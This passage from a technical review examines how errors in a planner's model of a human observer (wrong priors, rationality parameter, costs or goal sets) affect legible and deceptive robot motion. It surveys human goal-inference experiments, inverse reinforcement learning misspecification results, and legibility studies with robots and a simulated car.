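When β is small, the belief depends roughly on the sum of the gaps, which favors A (3.5) over B (2.4). When β is large, it depends mostly on the gap to the closest rival, which favors B (1.2) over A (0.5). B becomes the better plan at a β of about 0.8. A planner that assumes too high a β and wrongly picks B loses at most about 0.025, but one that assumes too low a β and wrongly picks A can lose 0.13. B, which separates the true goal from both decoys, is therefore the safer choice in this example.

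### A wrong prior

The effect of a prior is easiest to see in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability for the true goal divided by the probability against it. With two goals,

log-odds after the evidence = log-odds of the prior + β × gap

A wrong prior shifts the log-odds of every plan by the same constant. This cannot change which plan gives the strongest signal at a single moment, but it does change the gap needed to reach a given probability. An observer who starts at 0.2 instead of 0.5 begins 1.39 lower in log-odds, so the gap that the planner expected to bring her to 0.80 brings her only to 0.50. She needs a gap of 2.77 to reach 0.80, the same as the observer with equal priors and β = 0.5.

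Those two observers diverge as the evidence grows. To reach a probability of 0.99, the one with the low prior needs a gap of 6.0 and the one with the low β needs 9.2. A fixed amount of extra evidence offsets the low prior, but the low β discounts every new piece of evidence.

With three goals, a wrong prior can change the best plan, because it changes which decoy is most important to separate from the true goal. Suppose β is 1 and the observer gives the true goal and the first decoy 0.45 each, and the second decoy 0.10. Plan A, which separates the true goal sharply from the first decoy, raises the observer's probability for the true goal to 0.84, while plan B raises it to 0.73. A planner that assumed equal priors would choose B, leaving that probability 0.11 lower.

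In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) prove a similar contrast for a machine that teaches. The planner is a teacher who picks labelled examples, and the observer is a learner who keeps a score for each hypothesis. Whenever an example contradicts a hypothesis, the learner multiplies that hypothesis's score by 1 − η, so the learning rate η plays much the same part as β. The teacher looks for the smallest set of examples that brings the learner's expected error below a target.

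A wrong prior does limited damage. If the prior probability the teacher assumes for each hypothesis is within 20% of the learner's, the learner's final error is at most 1.5 times the target. There is no such guarantee for a mistake about η. For a mistake of any size, there are teaching problems in which the learner ends up with an error of at least one half, and others in which the teacher uses far more examples than it needs. Suppose there is a single wrong hypothesis, which starts with the same probability as the right one, and every example contradicts it. A teacher who assumes η = 0.5 stops after ten examples, expecting the learner to give the wrong hypothesis a probability below 0.001. If η is actually 0.1, the learner still gives it a probability of 0.26.

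Devidze and colleagues also simulated a learner telling moths from butterflies in 160 images. Teaching remained effective when the assumed prior was off by as much as 80%. Overestimating η left the learner with a high error, and underestimating it made the teaching set much larger. Most of the failure came from stopping at the wrong time rather than from choosing the wrong examples. This fits the two-bottle arithmetic, where a wrong β changes the threshold but not the best signal.

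### Wrong costs and missing goals

Dividing every cost by the same number has the same effect as lowering β. Savas and colleagues point out that a planner can include the observer's efficiency parameter in the observer's costs in this way and, if the observer cooperates, learn the rescaled costs from demonstrations. But a cost model can be wrong about some routes and right about others, and then the gap may change sign.

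Suppose the observer believes that a glass panel blocks the usual way to the left-hand bottle, so that the lowest-cost route to it starts with the outward swing. She then thinks the swing adds 0.5 units to the cost of the route to the true goal and nothing to the cost of the route to the decoy. The gap is −0.5, so she gives the true goal a probability of 0.38, while the planner expects 0.96. If she thinks a direct reach would add one unit to the decoy's route, she would have given the true goal a probability of 0.73 after seeing that reach. The swing scores 0.33 after its own cost is subtracted, so the misspecification cost is 0.40. Persiani and Hellström's scout robot avoids this mistake by planning for the commander's map.

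Leaving a goal out of the observer model can do similar harm. Suppose a salt shaker sits ten units from the hand, in the direction of the outward swing, and the observer considers it a possible goal but the planner does not. After the swing, the observer assigns a probability of 0.61 to the shaker and 0.37 to the true bottle. The direct reach would have given the true bottle 0.57. Exaggeration helps by moving the hand away from the known decoy, but here it moves the hand towards a decoy the planner has left out. Raising β would make the observer even more confident in the shaker. The total loss is 0.25, including the penalty for the swing.

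Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study a related mistake about the options a person had. Here the robot is the observer, and it can infer a person's preferences from her choice only by comparing it with what she turned down. If a shopper notices only the expensive, brightly packaged peanuts and buys them, a robot that thinks she also considered the cheap packet infers that she likes bright packaging.

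In simulations on four grids containing lava, Freedman and colleagues gave the robot a wrong set of options for the person it was observing, in five different ways. The median loss was zero for all five, because the robot's beliefs often did not shift enough to change its plan. They also prove that the average loss is zero if the person would choose the same option from the real and assumed sets, and if each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped. The worst losses came when each set contained options that the other lacked and the best option was missing from the person's. In extreme cases the robot mistakes the person's best available option for the worst and concludes the opposite of the truth. Even a simple error led to very poor inferences in one test, where the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed that she had also rejected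 a path that avoided the lava without reaching the goal.

### The order of the evidence

The cost-difference observer ignores the order of the moves. A person might give more weight to her first impression, or to what she saw last. Suppose an agent makes five moves that change the log-odds of the true goal by −1, −1, +1, +1 and +1, as on a path that heads for a decoy and then turns. The observer starts at even odds and multiplies each change by a weight. The weights either stay at 1, fall evenly from 1 to 0.2, or rise evenly from 0.2 to 1.

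| Weights | Probability of the true goal after two moves | After four | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Falling | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Rising | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

After the same five moves, one observer is fairly sure of the true goal while another still favours the decoy. The last deceptive point also depends on the weights. The true goal first becomes more probable than the decoy on the fifth move with equal weights and on the fourth with rising weights. With falling weights, it is still less probable at the end. A decoy-first planner that assumes falling weights predicts a final probability of 0.65 for the decoy, but the probability is 0.14 if the weights rise. The planner cannot avoid this by moving towards the decoy last, because the path has to end at the true goal.

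For a legible planner, the risk is putting the whole signal at the start. Suppose the first two moves add 2 and 1 to the log-odds and the next three are uninformative. An observer who gives later moves less weight ends at a probability of 0.94, but one who gives them more weight ends at 0.69. Reversing the order of the moves swaps the two results. Early exaggeration is still worthwhile if the observer makes up her mind early, because later moves don't matter. If she keeps revising and gives recent moves the most weight, the planner has to repeat the signal. Only experiments on how people weigh early and late actions can establish which case a planner faces.

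### When the machine is the observer

Most formal work on wrong models of behaviour reverses the roles, so that the machine observes and the person acts. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine infers a person's reward function, meaning what she is trying to achieve, from her actions. To do this it uses a model of how people act, which may be wrong and is usually again a Boltzmann model with rationality parameter β.

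Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a small error in the model of a person causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Their theorems compare the rewards that best explain the same data under two different models of the person. These theorems are also relevant to legible and deceptive planning, where the assumed and real observers may see the same behaviour but interpret it using different likelihoods.

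When actions are continuous, as with a steering angle, any data set and any assumed model allow a possible true model that is as close to the assumed one as you like, but for which the squared error in the inferred reward parameters exceeds half of the largest possible squared error. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions that appear in the data. In one example, it makes actions in a tiny interval around the observed one a billion times more likely, but only if the reward parameter is below 0.001. The interval is so narrow that the two models hardly differ overall, but the observed action becomes overwhelming evidence that the parameter is below 0.001.

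Hong and colleagues regard this as unlikely in practice, and their second result excludes it by assuming strong log-concavity. Roughly, once raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. Then

expected squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the two models

The constant c measures how strongly the assumption holds. The divergence (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) is averaged over the situations the person meets, so, unlike ε in the 2ε bound, it is unaffected by behaviour that never occurs. That suits a machine that passively watches a person, but a belief-targeting planner chooses the behaviour itself and may pick actions that have little weight in the average.

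They also bound the divergence for particular biases. If a person misjudges how her actions affect the world, the divergence is at most 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² times the size of her misjudgement, where γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 1,000, so the bound guarantees little even though it is linear in the misjudgement.

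The simulations were more encouraging. In grid tasks and a spacecraft-landing game, the reward error shrank as the assumed model got closer to the simulated person. Hong and colleagues then trained a policy to imitate ten people, who did not allow properly for gravity and so often crashed before moving far enough sideways. Moving the assumed model step by step towards this policy reduced the reward error, with no sudden failures. A single policy averaged over all ten people stood in for a real person, so the test cannot show what happens when individuals differ.

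Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors leave the inferred reward function ranking all policies correctly, given unlimited data. For the Boltzmann model, only a wrong β does, because it just rescales the inferred reward. This is consistent with the three-goal reversal, where the observer has seen only part of a plan and cannot rescale the goals on her list. If the machine needs only the best policies, the Boltzmann model tolerates any person who takes every action with some probability and the best actions most often. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error.

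Skalse and Abate later replace this pass-or-fail test with a distance from 0 to 1, which is zero when two reward functions rank all policies identically (*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, 2024). They prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor, or in the model of how actions change the world, rules out any guarantee that the distance stays below 0.5. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about both kinds of error.

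This does not contradict the linear bound of Hong and colleagues, because the two results measure different things. Hong and colleagues measure squared distance between reward parameters and assume that a single reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can be close by that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders, as do a reward multiplied by a tiny number and the negative of that scaled reward. They also object that nobody has shown how often strong log-concavity holds. Their own impossibility results, however, allow every possible reward function, so some pair will always fit the behaviour equally well and still disagree. They acknowledge that restricting the set may remove such pairs. In their earlier paper, the problem with the discount factor disappears if each candidate reward is nonzero on only one transition, which is close to the short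 lists of goals that legible and deceptive planners use. For those planners, leaving out a goal is therefore a greater concern than the impossibility results.

The Boltzmann assumption may be hard to give up. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person still learning the task. An observer who assumes only that the learner's total regret stays low in the long run can infer the preferred action in each state, but generally nothing about how the other actions compare. Stronger guarantees require assumptions closer to Boltzmann rationality.

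A model that predicts behaviour better does not always lead to better inferences. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows this for robots that learn from people who may or may not be deliberately teaching them. It also proves that a robot that mistakenly takes a teacher's actions literally does at least as well as one that mistakenly looks for teaching in the actions of someone who is only doing the task. The proof requires the person and the robot to have the same payoff, so it applies to legible planning but not to deception.

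## How people infer goals and where they depart from the model

Whether errors in a planner's observer model have serious consequences depends on how people infer goals. To study this, researchers usually show people an animated agent, stop it partway, and ask where it is going. They then compare the answers with several models' predictions.

### Aliens in a maze

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) told sixteen people that scientists had filmed intelligent aliens, each heading for a different goal. Each alien appeared as a small circle moving across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, towards one of three goals marked A, B and C. A wall stood in its way, sometimes with a gap it could pass through. Each of the 99 animations stopped before the alien arrived, and participants then picked the most likely goal and rated the other two against it on a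 nine-point scale. Baker and colleagues scaled each person's ratings to add up to one before averaging them.

Baker and colleagues compared the averages with four models. All four assume that the alien usually takes the best steps toward its goal, and β sets how reliably it does so. The models differ in what can count as a goal. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with a woman who is walking down the street, stops, and runs back the other way.

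- Under the fixed-goal model, she has one goal and is pursuing it erratically.
- Under the changing-goal model, she has changed her mind. She may do so after any action, with probability γ.
- Under the subgoal model, she had an errand to finish first, such as posting a letter.
- The last-move model ignores everything except her most recent action. It is the changing-goal model with γ set to 1.

The changing-goal model matched people's judgements best, with β = 2 and γ = 0.25.

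When the wall was solid, the way round it was essentially the shortest route to both A and B, and people rated the two goals about equally until the alien had passed the wall. When the wall had a gap, people rated B lower by the seventh step of the same path, since an alien heading for B could have gone through the gap. They took account of a route the alien had not used, as a cost-difference observer would.

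γ matters to planners because it makes old evidence count for less. Suppose there are two goals, and an agent that changes its mind chooses again between them at random. After the earlier legible signal, which adds 2 and 1 to the log-odds in the first two moves and nothing in the next three, a fixed-goal observer gives the true goal a probability of 0.95. An observer with γ = 0.25 gives it 0.67, because she thinks the agent may have changed its mind since the signal. The effect of a feint fades too. In the earlier example, with changes of −1, −1, +1, +1 and +1, the changing-goal observer gives the true goal 0.71 after the fourth move instead of 0.50. She favours recent evidence because she reasonably believes that agents can change their goals, not because her memory is poor.

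Baker and colleagues' experiment could not have detected a poor memory, because the circle left a trail showing its whole path, which they included as a memory aid. Participants also saw all the shortest animations before any of the longer ones, so that seeing a longer path would not influence how they judged its beginning. The ratings therefore measure what people conclude from a path they can still see, not how firmly they hold a conclusion they reached a few seconds earlier.

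In one further experiment, people saw more of a path and then judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In another, they predicted what an agent would do next. Baker and colleagues conclude from all three experiments that people infer goals approximately rationally and are flexible about what they count as a goal.

### Thinking time and easy goals

Most models leave out how long an agent thinks and whether it can achieve the goal at all. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024) introduces these two cues with the example of a security guard who watches someone stop for a long time outside a locked door. The person may want to get into the conference room behind it, even though that is currently impossible. If the person had walked straight past, the guard would have guessed that they were going to the lounge further on.

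Zhang and colleagues tested both cues with Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes a box to a target position. They recruited 100 people online and excluded five whose times or step counts were abnormal. The remaining 95 first tried to solve 23 puzzles. Nine of these had no solution, and participants could press a button to declare a puzzle unsolvable. They then saw the same maps with two possible targets and judged which target another player was aiming for. They answered on a six-point scale from "very confident A" to "very confident B", which the researchers converted to probabilities from 1 to 0.

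In 20 of these problems, participants saw only the map. In another 40, the player made two forced moves and then a key step, the first that involved a real choice. These 40 formed pairs that differed only in the direction of the key step or in how long the player paused before it.

| Type of map | Goal rated | Before any action | After a key step meant to favour it | After a key step meant to favour the other goal |
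|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: the step points to one goal | The solvable goal | 0.56 | 0.81 (moves towards it) | 0.24 (moves away) |
| Easy-goal: one goal is much easier | The easy goal | 0.69 | 0.86 (short pause) | 0.75 (long pause) |
| Competing-path: one goal has two good routes | The goal with one good route | 0.50 | 0.58 (short pause) | 0.56 (long pause) |

Changing the direction of the step moved the average rating by 0.57. Changing the pause moved it by 0.11 on the easy-goal maps and by only 0.02 on the competing-path maps. This difference may be because a pause was a better clue to a hard goal than to a choice of routes. When the participants played themselves, they thought for 7.75 seconds with the hard goal and 2.84 with the easy one, but a choice between two good routes slowed them only from 5.94 seconds to 6.83.

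Before seeing any action, people preferred goals that could be reached. When only one of the two had a solution, 61% of responses favoured it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is really a preference for easy goals, with an unsolvable goal as the extreme case of a hard one. On the easy-goal maps, people leaned towards the easy goal to much the same extent whether or not the harder one had a solution. A simple formula for the prior captures this. Each goal gets a difficulty score of 5 plus the length of its shortest solution, with a cap of 26 on the length, which is also the figure for unsolvable goals. The prior for goal A is then

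P(A) = score of B / (score of A + score of B)

For goals that take 10 and 20 steps, the scores are 15 and 25, and the easier goal has a prior probability of 0.63. Across the 20 maps, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the average ratings. Planners often assume equal priors for convenience, but that would be wrong for these observers whenever one goal is plainly easier. However, the participants had just tried the puzzles themselves, so they had an unusually good idea of which goals were easy.

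Zhang and colleagues then combined three priors with five likelihoods and compared all fifteen models with the ratings. The offline likelihood is Ramírez and Geffner's, which compares optimal plans. The online likelihood comes from a planner that looks some way ahead, acts and plans again. Zhang and colleagues ran this planner 100 times for each goal and counted how often it took the observed step. The empirical likelihood is based on counts of what participants did when they had that goal themselves. The online and empirical likelihoods each had two versions, one with thinking time and one without.

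The best overall model used the easy-goal prior and the online likelihood without thinking time. Adding thinking time improved its predictions on the easy-goal maps but worsened them on the other two map types. The choice of likelihood mattered much more than the choice of prior, and the offline likelihood did substantially worse than the rest.

The offline likelihood was at a disadvantage, because Zhang and colleagues had designed the easy-goal and competing-path maps so that an optimal planner would find the key step equally good for either goal. An observer who assumes optimal planning therefore learns nothing from the step, yet people's rating of the easy goal rose from 0.69 even after a long pause. Assuming that the agent plans only briefly can explain this rise. Suppose that 90 of 100 simulated players take the step when they have the easy goal, but only 60 of 100 do when they have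 the hard one, because the other 40 have not planned that far ahead. The step then raises the probability of the easy goal from 0.69 to 0.77.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people look at actions first and turn to timing and solvability when the actions are uninformative. Planners that hide the goal create this situation deliberately. When the robot arm goes up the middle between the two bottles, its movements don't indicate which one it is reaching for, so an observer may attend to other cues, such as a pause or the fact that one bottle is easier to grip. The planners with cost-based observers leave out timing. This matters little for a legible planner, whose actions are informative, but it could spoil a plan to hide the goal.

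### Observers who allow for mistakes

A Boltzmann agent behaves as if it has worked out the value of every option but sometimes picks a worse one. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) replace it with an agent that does not think everything through.

1. The agent draws a random budget, the number of situations it is willing to consider. Very large budgets are rare, and so are very small ones.
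2. It searches ahead from where it is, usually exploring the most promising situation next but sometimes a less promising one.
3. When it finds the goal or exhausts the budget, it carries out whatever partial plan it has, then draws a new budget and plans again.

The observer keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. As she sees new actions, she extends the guesses, gives more weight to those that still match what she sees, and drops the rest. She never has to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance. In a maze with doors and keys, this took less than a second per step on average, compared with 154 seconds for a standard Boltzmann method.

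In that maze, an agent wants one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead may use its key on the first of two doors and lock itself out of the gem it wants. No plan that contains the observed actions can then reach that gem, so a cost-difference observer computes an infinite cost difference and assigns the goal zero probability, just when the goal becomes obvious to a person.

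In a pilot study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed eight people ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed. Their model's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann observer. The sample was small, and the Boltzmann observer's noise setting was left at its default of 1, which may not have been the best value.

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) ran a larger comparison and fitted the settings of every model, including the Boltzmann one. They also added two kinds of error to the agent. It may carry out an action it did not intend, or temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, as when someone who means to spell "pear" in lettered blocks stacks "paer".

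In the maze task, 18 of 20 recruits gave usable answers on 16 paths. They identified the red gem as the agent's goal as soon as the agent unlocked the first door in front of the gem, although they could see that the agent would now get stuck. The Boltzmann observer's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one still reachable without a key. In the block task, 27 of 32 recruits gave usable answers. Once all four letters were stacked as "paer", their average judgement favoured "pear", while the Boltzmann observer rated "reap" more likely because it takes fewer moves to reach. The full model's correlation with the average judgements was 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks, higher than the Boltzmann model's in both tasks.

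When the only mistakes were slips, the Boltzmann model did slightly better in the maze than the full model. It also did well on planning mistakes in the block task, because the agent could undo them in one or two actions and ordinary noise was enough to explain them. The full model is most useful when a mistake is large or irreversible.

With every step costing 1, the best-fitting value of the Boltzmann model's noise setting, β, was 2 in the block task and 0.125 in the maze, the lowest value that Alanqary and colleagues tried. People probably do not expect an agent to be sixteen times less efficient in a maze. The Boltzmann model can account for a wasted key only through a low β, so the fitted value partly reflects whatever the model gets wrong about planning. A designer who measures β on one task and uses it on another could therefore be far off.

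People seem to make these allowances without thinking. When participants were asked about the last paths they had seen, they noticed a mistake, if there was one, 81% of the time in the maze and 70% of the time in the block task. But they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time.

This complicates a belief-targeting planner's task, because an observer who allows for mistakes can explain any detour as one. Such an observer might take the robot arm's outward swing for clumsiness, and the swing would then be weaker evidence than its cost difference implies. Neither study tested this, as their agents only pursued goals, well or badly.

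### Early commitment

People may also stop revising too soon. In *Extended Goal Recognition*, Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021) cite an experiment in which Vered, Kaminka and Biham (2016) compared people with a goal-recognition program. The people ruled out goals too quickly, committed too early, and kept believing in a goal after they should have judged it improbable. Vered and colleagues suggested that participants were using knowledge from outside the problem. Masters and colleagues think participants may have been using each conclusion as the starting point for the next.

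They build this idea into a model of a fallible observer. At each step, her previous probabilities become her new prior. Her β also changes from step to step, according to how well the latest move fits the goal that she already thinks most likely:

β = exp(distance to that goal before the move − distance after it − length of the move)

A move straight towards the expected goal gives a β of 1. A one-unit move that leaves the agent at the same distance from the goal gives 0.37, and a one-unit move directly away gives 0.14. The observer therefore gives full weight to evidence that confirms her belief and less to evidence against it.

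The effects are large. In Ramírez and Geffner's grid example, where the agent wanders to E, updating the prior after every step is enough to leave D more probable than E even after the agent arrives. In another example, an agent zigzags between two outer goals and finishes at the one in the middle. An ordinary recogniser ends by giving the middle goal a probability of 0.49, more than either rival. The extended observer gives it 0.04 and still gives 0.96 to the first outer goal the agent approached. Masters and Sardiña's rule that the true goal must look most likely once the agent is within a certain distance of it therefore no longer holds for the extended observer.

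This persistence comes partly from the way the model counts evidence. Bayes' rule, applied step by step, multiplies the old probabilities by the likelihood of the *new* evidence. Masters and colleagues present their formula as a more careful use of prior probabilities, but it multiplies the old probabilities by a likelihood based on the whole sequence that the observer remembers. It therefore counts the first move again at every step for as long as she remembers it. Over five moves with β fixed at 1, the first counts five times and the last once. For the same feint of −1, −1, +1, +1 and +1, this repeated counting gives the true goal a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.73. People might dwell on first impressions in this way, but that would be a bias, and its strength in the model was not estimated from human data.

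The model also limits the observer's attention and memory. When several things happen at once, she records only the one with the highest product of magnitude (how eye-catching it is) and relevance (how well it fits an efficient plan for some known goal). Her memories fade at a fixed rate until they disappear. If she forgets where the agent started, she measures its detours from the first point she still remembers.

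Masters and colleagues use forgetting to show how false beliefs can arise even when the observer sees every action, but forgetting can also work against a deceiver, because a feint misleads the observer only while she remembers it. In the two-bottle example, suppose the hand moves four units straight at the decoy and then four units towards the true goal. An observer with β = 1 who remembers the whole movement gives the true goal a probability of 0.89. If she has forgotten the first four units, the rest looks like an efficient reach that began near the decoy and headed away from it, and she gives the true goal 0.98.

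### Evidence from stage magic

Masters, Smith and Kirley (2021), in *Extended Goal Recognition*, a second paper with the same main title, support the model with nine magic tricks. Magicians, working in full view, reliably make strangers believe false things, even though the strangers know they are about to be fooled.

In one trick, the magician tosses a ball into the air and catches it twice, then only pretends to toss it a third time. The ball seems to vanish, and most viewers say they saw it leave his hand. Masters and colleagues take this as a case of priming, in which the first two tosses create an expectation that the viewer mistakes for a perception. In another trick, a spectator memorises one of five cards. The magician pockets a card and shows that the spectator's is missing from the other four. The trick works because someone who concentrates on one card barely registers the others.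 Masters and colleagues compare this to the well-known experiment in which people counting the passes in a ball game fail to notice a man in a gorilla suit.

Researchers have measured some of these effects in people by testing whether they see or remember an event. Nobody in the gorilla experiment was asked to infer a goal. The link between missing an event and forming a false belief about where an agent is heading is part of the model, which Masters and colleagues acknowledge they have not formally tested in experiments. They illustrate it with a board game in which one player secretly links two points with red tokens and the other tries to work out which two. After two turns, the calculated values are highest for the true pair under an ordinary recogniser, at 0.21, and for a false pair under the extended model, at 0.30.

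Magic is also a selective source of evidence, because performers keep only the tricks that work. They control the stage, the props and when the audience looks. Their success is good evidence that someone with those advantages can exploit attention and memory, but weaker evidence about an ordinary observer watching a robot cross a room, who has one moving object to follow and no patter to distract her.

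The observer model that best fits Baker and colleagues' participants gives more weight to recent moves, whereas the extended observer gives more weight to early ones. The two may describe different conditions. People can reconsider the whole path while it is still on the screen, but once it disappears, they may have only their earlier judgment to rely on. A direct test would show people the same informative moves in different orders, with and without a visible trail, and track each person's belief to the end. Baker and colleagues' first experiment did not do this. Zhang and colleagues varied only one step, and the paths in the studies of mistaken agents were chosen to illustrate kinds of error. These results therefore don't establish which weighting a planner should assume.

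### Average judgements and a single observer

These studies nearly always fit models to averages across people, which can hide how individuals think. Suppose ten people watch a robot reach for one of two objects. Each person gives the correct object a probability of 0.5 until something convinces her, then becomes certain, and one person becomes certain at each step. The average rises smoothly from 0.5 to 1, and a Bayesian model could match it almost perfectly without describing any of the ten. When the average reaches 0.8, six people are certain and four are still at 0.5, so a robot that stops signalling then leaves those four without knowing its goal.

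This problem arises in these experiments because of how they collect answers. In Alanqary and colleagues' study, participants ticked one or more goals, and each person's probability was split equally among the goals they ticked. With three gems, a ticked goal could only get a probability of 1, one half or one third, so finer gradations appeared only after averaging. Zhang and colleagues let people express degrees of confidence, but in their worked example, an average of 0.76 for goal A comes from three people who are very confident of A and two who lean slightly towards B. Alanqary and colleagues leave open how well their method describes individual people's inferences.

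As a measure of fit, correlation also ignores scale. If people's average ratings at three moments are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and a model predicts 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the correlation is 1. As with a wrong β, a planner that uses this model and waits for a probability of 0.85 would stop too soon, when people's average rating is only 0.8.

The participants also had help that a real-time observer lacks. The animation stopped when they had to answer, they chose from a short list of goals that included the true one, and in some cases they could see the path or had solved the same puzzle themselves. In Alanqary and colleagues' study, they also earned money for correct answers. Someone who glances up from work at a moving robot has none of these advantages, so attention and memory are likely to matter more for her than for the participants.

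A model that fits average judgments well is still useful for one kind of planner. If a planner's score is the observer's probability for a goal minus a penalty for the path, as in the two-bottle example, its expected score with a random member of the group depends only on the group's average belief. A planner that meets many strangers once each can therefore maximise its expected score without knowing how any of them thinks, if the model's probabilities are right and the strangers resemble the participants. A robot needs a model of the individual if it works beside the same person every day or has to be sure that a person has understood before it moves on.

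## Legible behaviour tested on people

An observer model that matches people's average judgements of ordinary paths may still produce poor legible plans, so experimenters have to test the plans themselves on people. Many experiments compare a legible plan with an ordinary one. If people recognise the goal sooner from the legible plan, planning for an observer helped, but a different observer model might have helped more. To learn how much the observer model matters, experimenters have to compare legible plans based on different observer models.

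### How far exaggeration helps

Dragan and Srinivasa compared legible with ordinary motion in videos of three characters: a dot on a screen, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, and a person. Each reached for one of two objects close together, either directly or with an outward swing that the researchers' formula scored as more legible. They slowed the videos down, kept HERB's elbow and finger movements the same in both reaches, and cropped out the person's head so that viewers could not guess the goal from the person's gaze.

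Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some of them watched a single reach and stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. A wrong guess scored zero, and a right guess scored more the earlier it came. Scores averaged 6.75 for the swing and 5.73 for the direct reach, while guessing at random moments would have averaged 2.5. If the two reaches were equally legible, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.019). But the effect was small. The type of reach accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores, and the effect was weaker for the human character than for the dot and HERB. The researchers suspect that people lose confidence when a human moves even slightly oddly.

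The other participants rated how well each reach matched the one they had imagined. The direct reach was the better match for the dot but not for HERB, and many people drew a path for HERB that looked more like the swing. The planner therefore had the wrong cost function for HERB's viewers, yet the swing still helped them recognise the goal. This makes sense if viewers expect HERB to curve in from the right when it reaches for the right-hand object, because a swing to the right would then still suggest that object.

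Since the formula favours ever larger swings, Dragan and Srinivasa also tested how much exaggeration people can use. They made seven paths for the dot, the direct one and six others with ceilings on path cost that doubled at each step from 10 to 320. Of 320 recruits, 297 gave usable answers. Every path with a ceiling of 20 or more was more legible than the direct path. The average score peaked at a ceiling of 40, although the formula predicted further gains.

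The score did not fall significantly when the ceiling rose above 40. Dragan and Srinivasa had expected a fall, and their measure could have hidden one. With the largest swing, people tended to stop the video either near the start or at the end, so their answers didn't show what they believed in between. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a path, guessed the goal and rated their confidence, which counted as negative if the guess was wrong. Confidence was higher with a ceiling of 40 than with the direct path or a ceiling of 320. (The paper prints p = 0.45 for one of these comparisons, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.02, so 0.45 is probably a misprint.) People also believed much more strongly at 320 than at 40 that the dot was heading for neither object.

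All seven paths came from the same observer model, so the experiment cannot show whether another model would have produced a better path. It does show that a misspecified model can lead the planner to a path that people find harder to understand. Without a ceiling, the planner would choose a path at least as extreme as the one at 320, which people understood less well than the one at 40. The best ceiling probably depends on the scene and the cost function, so a designer would have to find it again for each new task.

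### Teaching people how a car drives

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, varied the assumed observer. Their robot, a simulated self-driving car, tries to convey its objective, which is how it weighs keeping its distance from other cars against things like braking, turning and getting into the right lane. Someone who understands this trade-off can predict what the car will do in traffic they have not seen it handle. The car always drives in the best way for its objective and never exaggerates, while the planner chooses which situations to show.

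Some situations are much more informative than others. A cautious car and an aggressive one may change into an empty lane in the same way, but only the aggressive one will speed up to cut in front of another car. The planner chose from 21,216 motorway situations, each with three lanes and one other car. At each step, it added the example that most increased the probability the modelled observer assigned to the true objective. It stopped at ten examples, or earlier if another would not help.

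The simplest observer model is the exact-inference learner. Whenever she sees the car drive, she discards every objective for which that exact path would not have been the best. She must therefore perceive the path perfectly and know the best path for every candidate objective.

Huang and colleagues doubted that people could infer objectives exactly, so they also tried approximate learners. These learners compare the path they see with the best path for each candidate objective. Some keep an objective only if the two paths are within a fixed tolerance. Others keep every objective but multiply its weight by exp(−λ × distance), where λ sets how fast the weight falls as distance grows. The distance between two paths can be physical, or it can be the reward lost by taking the observed path instead of the best one. A third measure treats two paths as identical if they follow the same strategy,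 such as merging behind the other car. The two rules are equivalent under this measure, which leaves five distinct approximate learners.

Suppose there are three candidate objectives, A, B and C, and the car is following A. The best path for B is 0.1 metres away from the observed path on average, and the best path for C is 3 metres away.

| Learner | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Probability of A |
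|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Tolerance of 0.5 metres | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Gradual, λ = 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

The exact learner is certain after one example, while the other two can hardly tell A from B. The gradual learner that measures lost reward is the Boltzmann observer, with λ in place of β and lost reward in place of the cost difference. The study therefore tests the usual observer model of legible planning alongside alternatives. Huang and colleagues chose values for the tolerance and λ that made the planner show several different examples, since they expected people to need more than one or two. They did not fit these values to human data.

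Before testing people, the researchers generated a set of examples for each assumed learner, added a random set, and gave every set to every simulated learner. The resulting table shows how much worse each learner did when the examples were designed for a different one. The exact learner did no worse, because every set, even the random one, contained enough information to rule out all the wrong objectives. The approximate learners learned very little from the random set. The sets designed for learners who compare physical distance worked well across learner types.

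When the planner assumed an exact learner, it chose a single example. Every rival objective would have led to at least a slightly different path in that example, so an exact learner would need no other examples. A person who can't see such small differences would still have many objectives to choose from.

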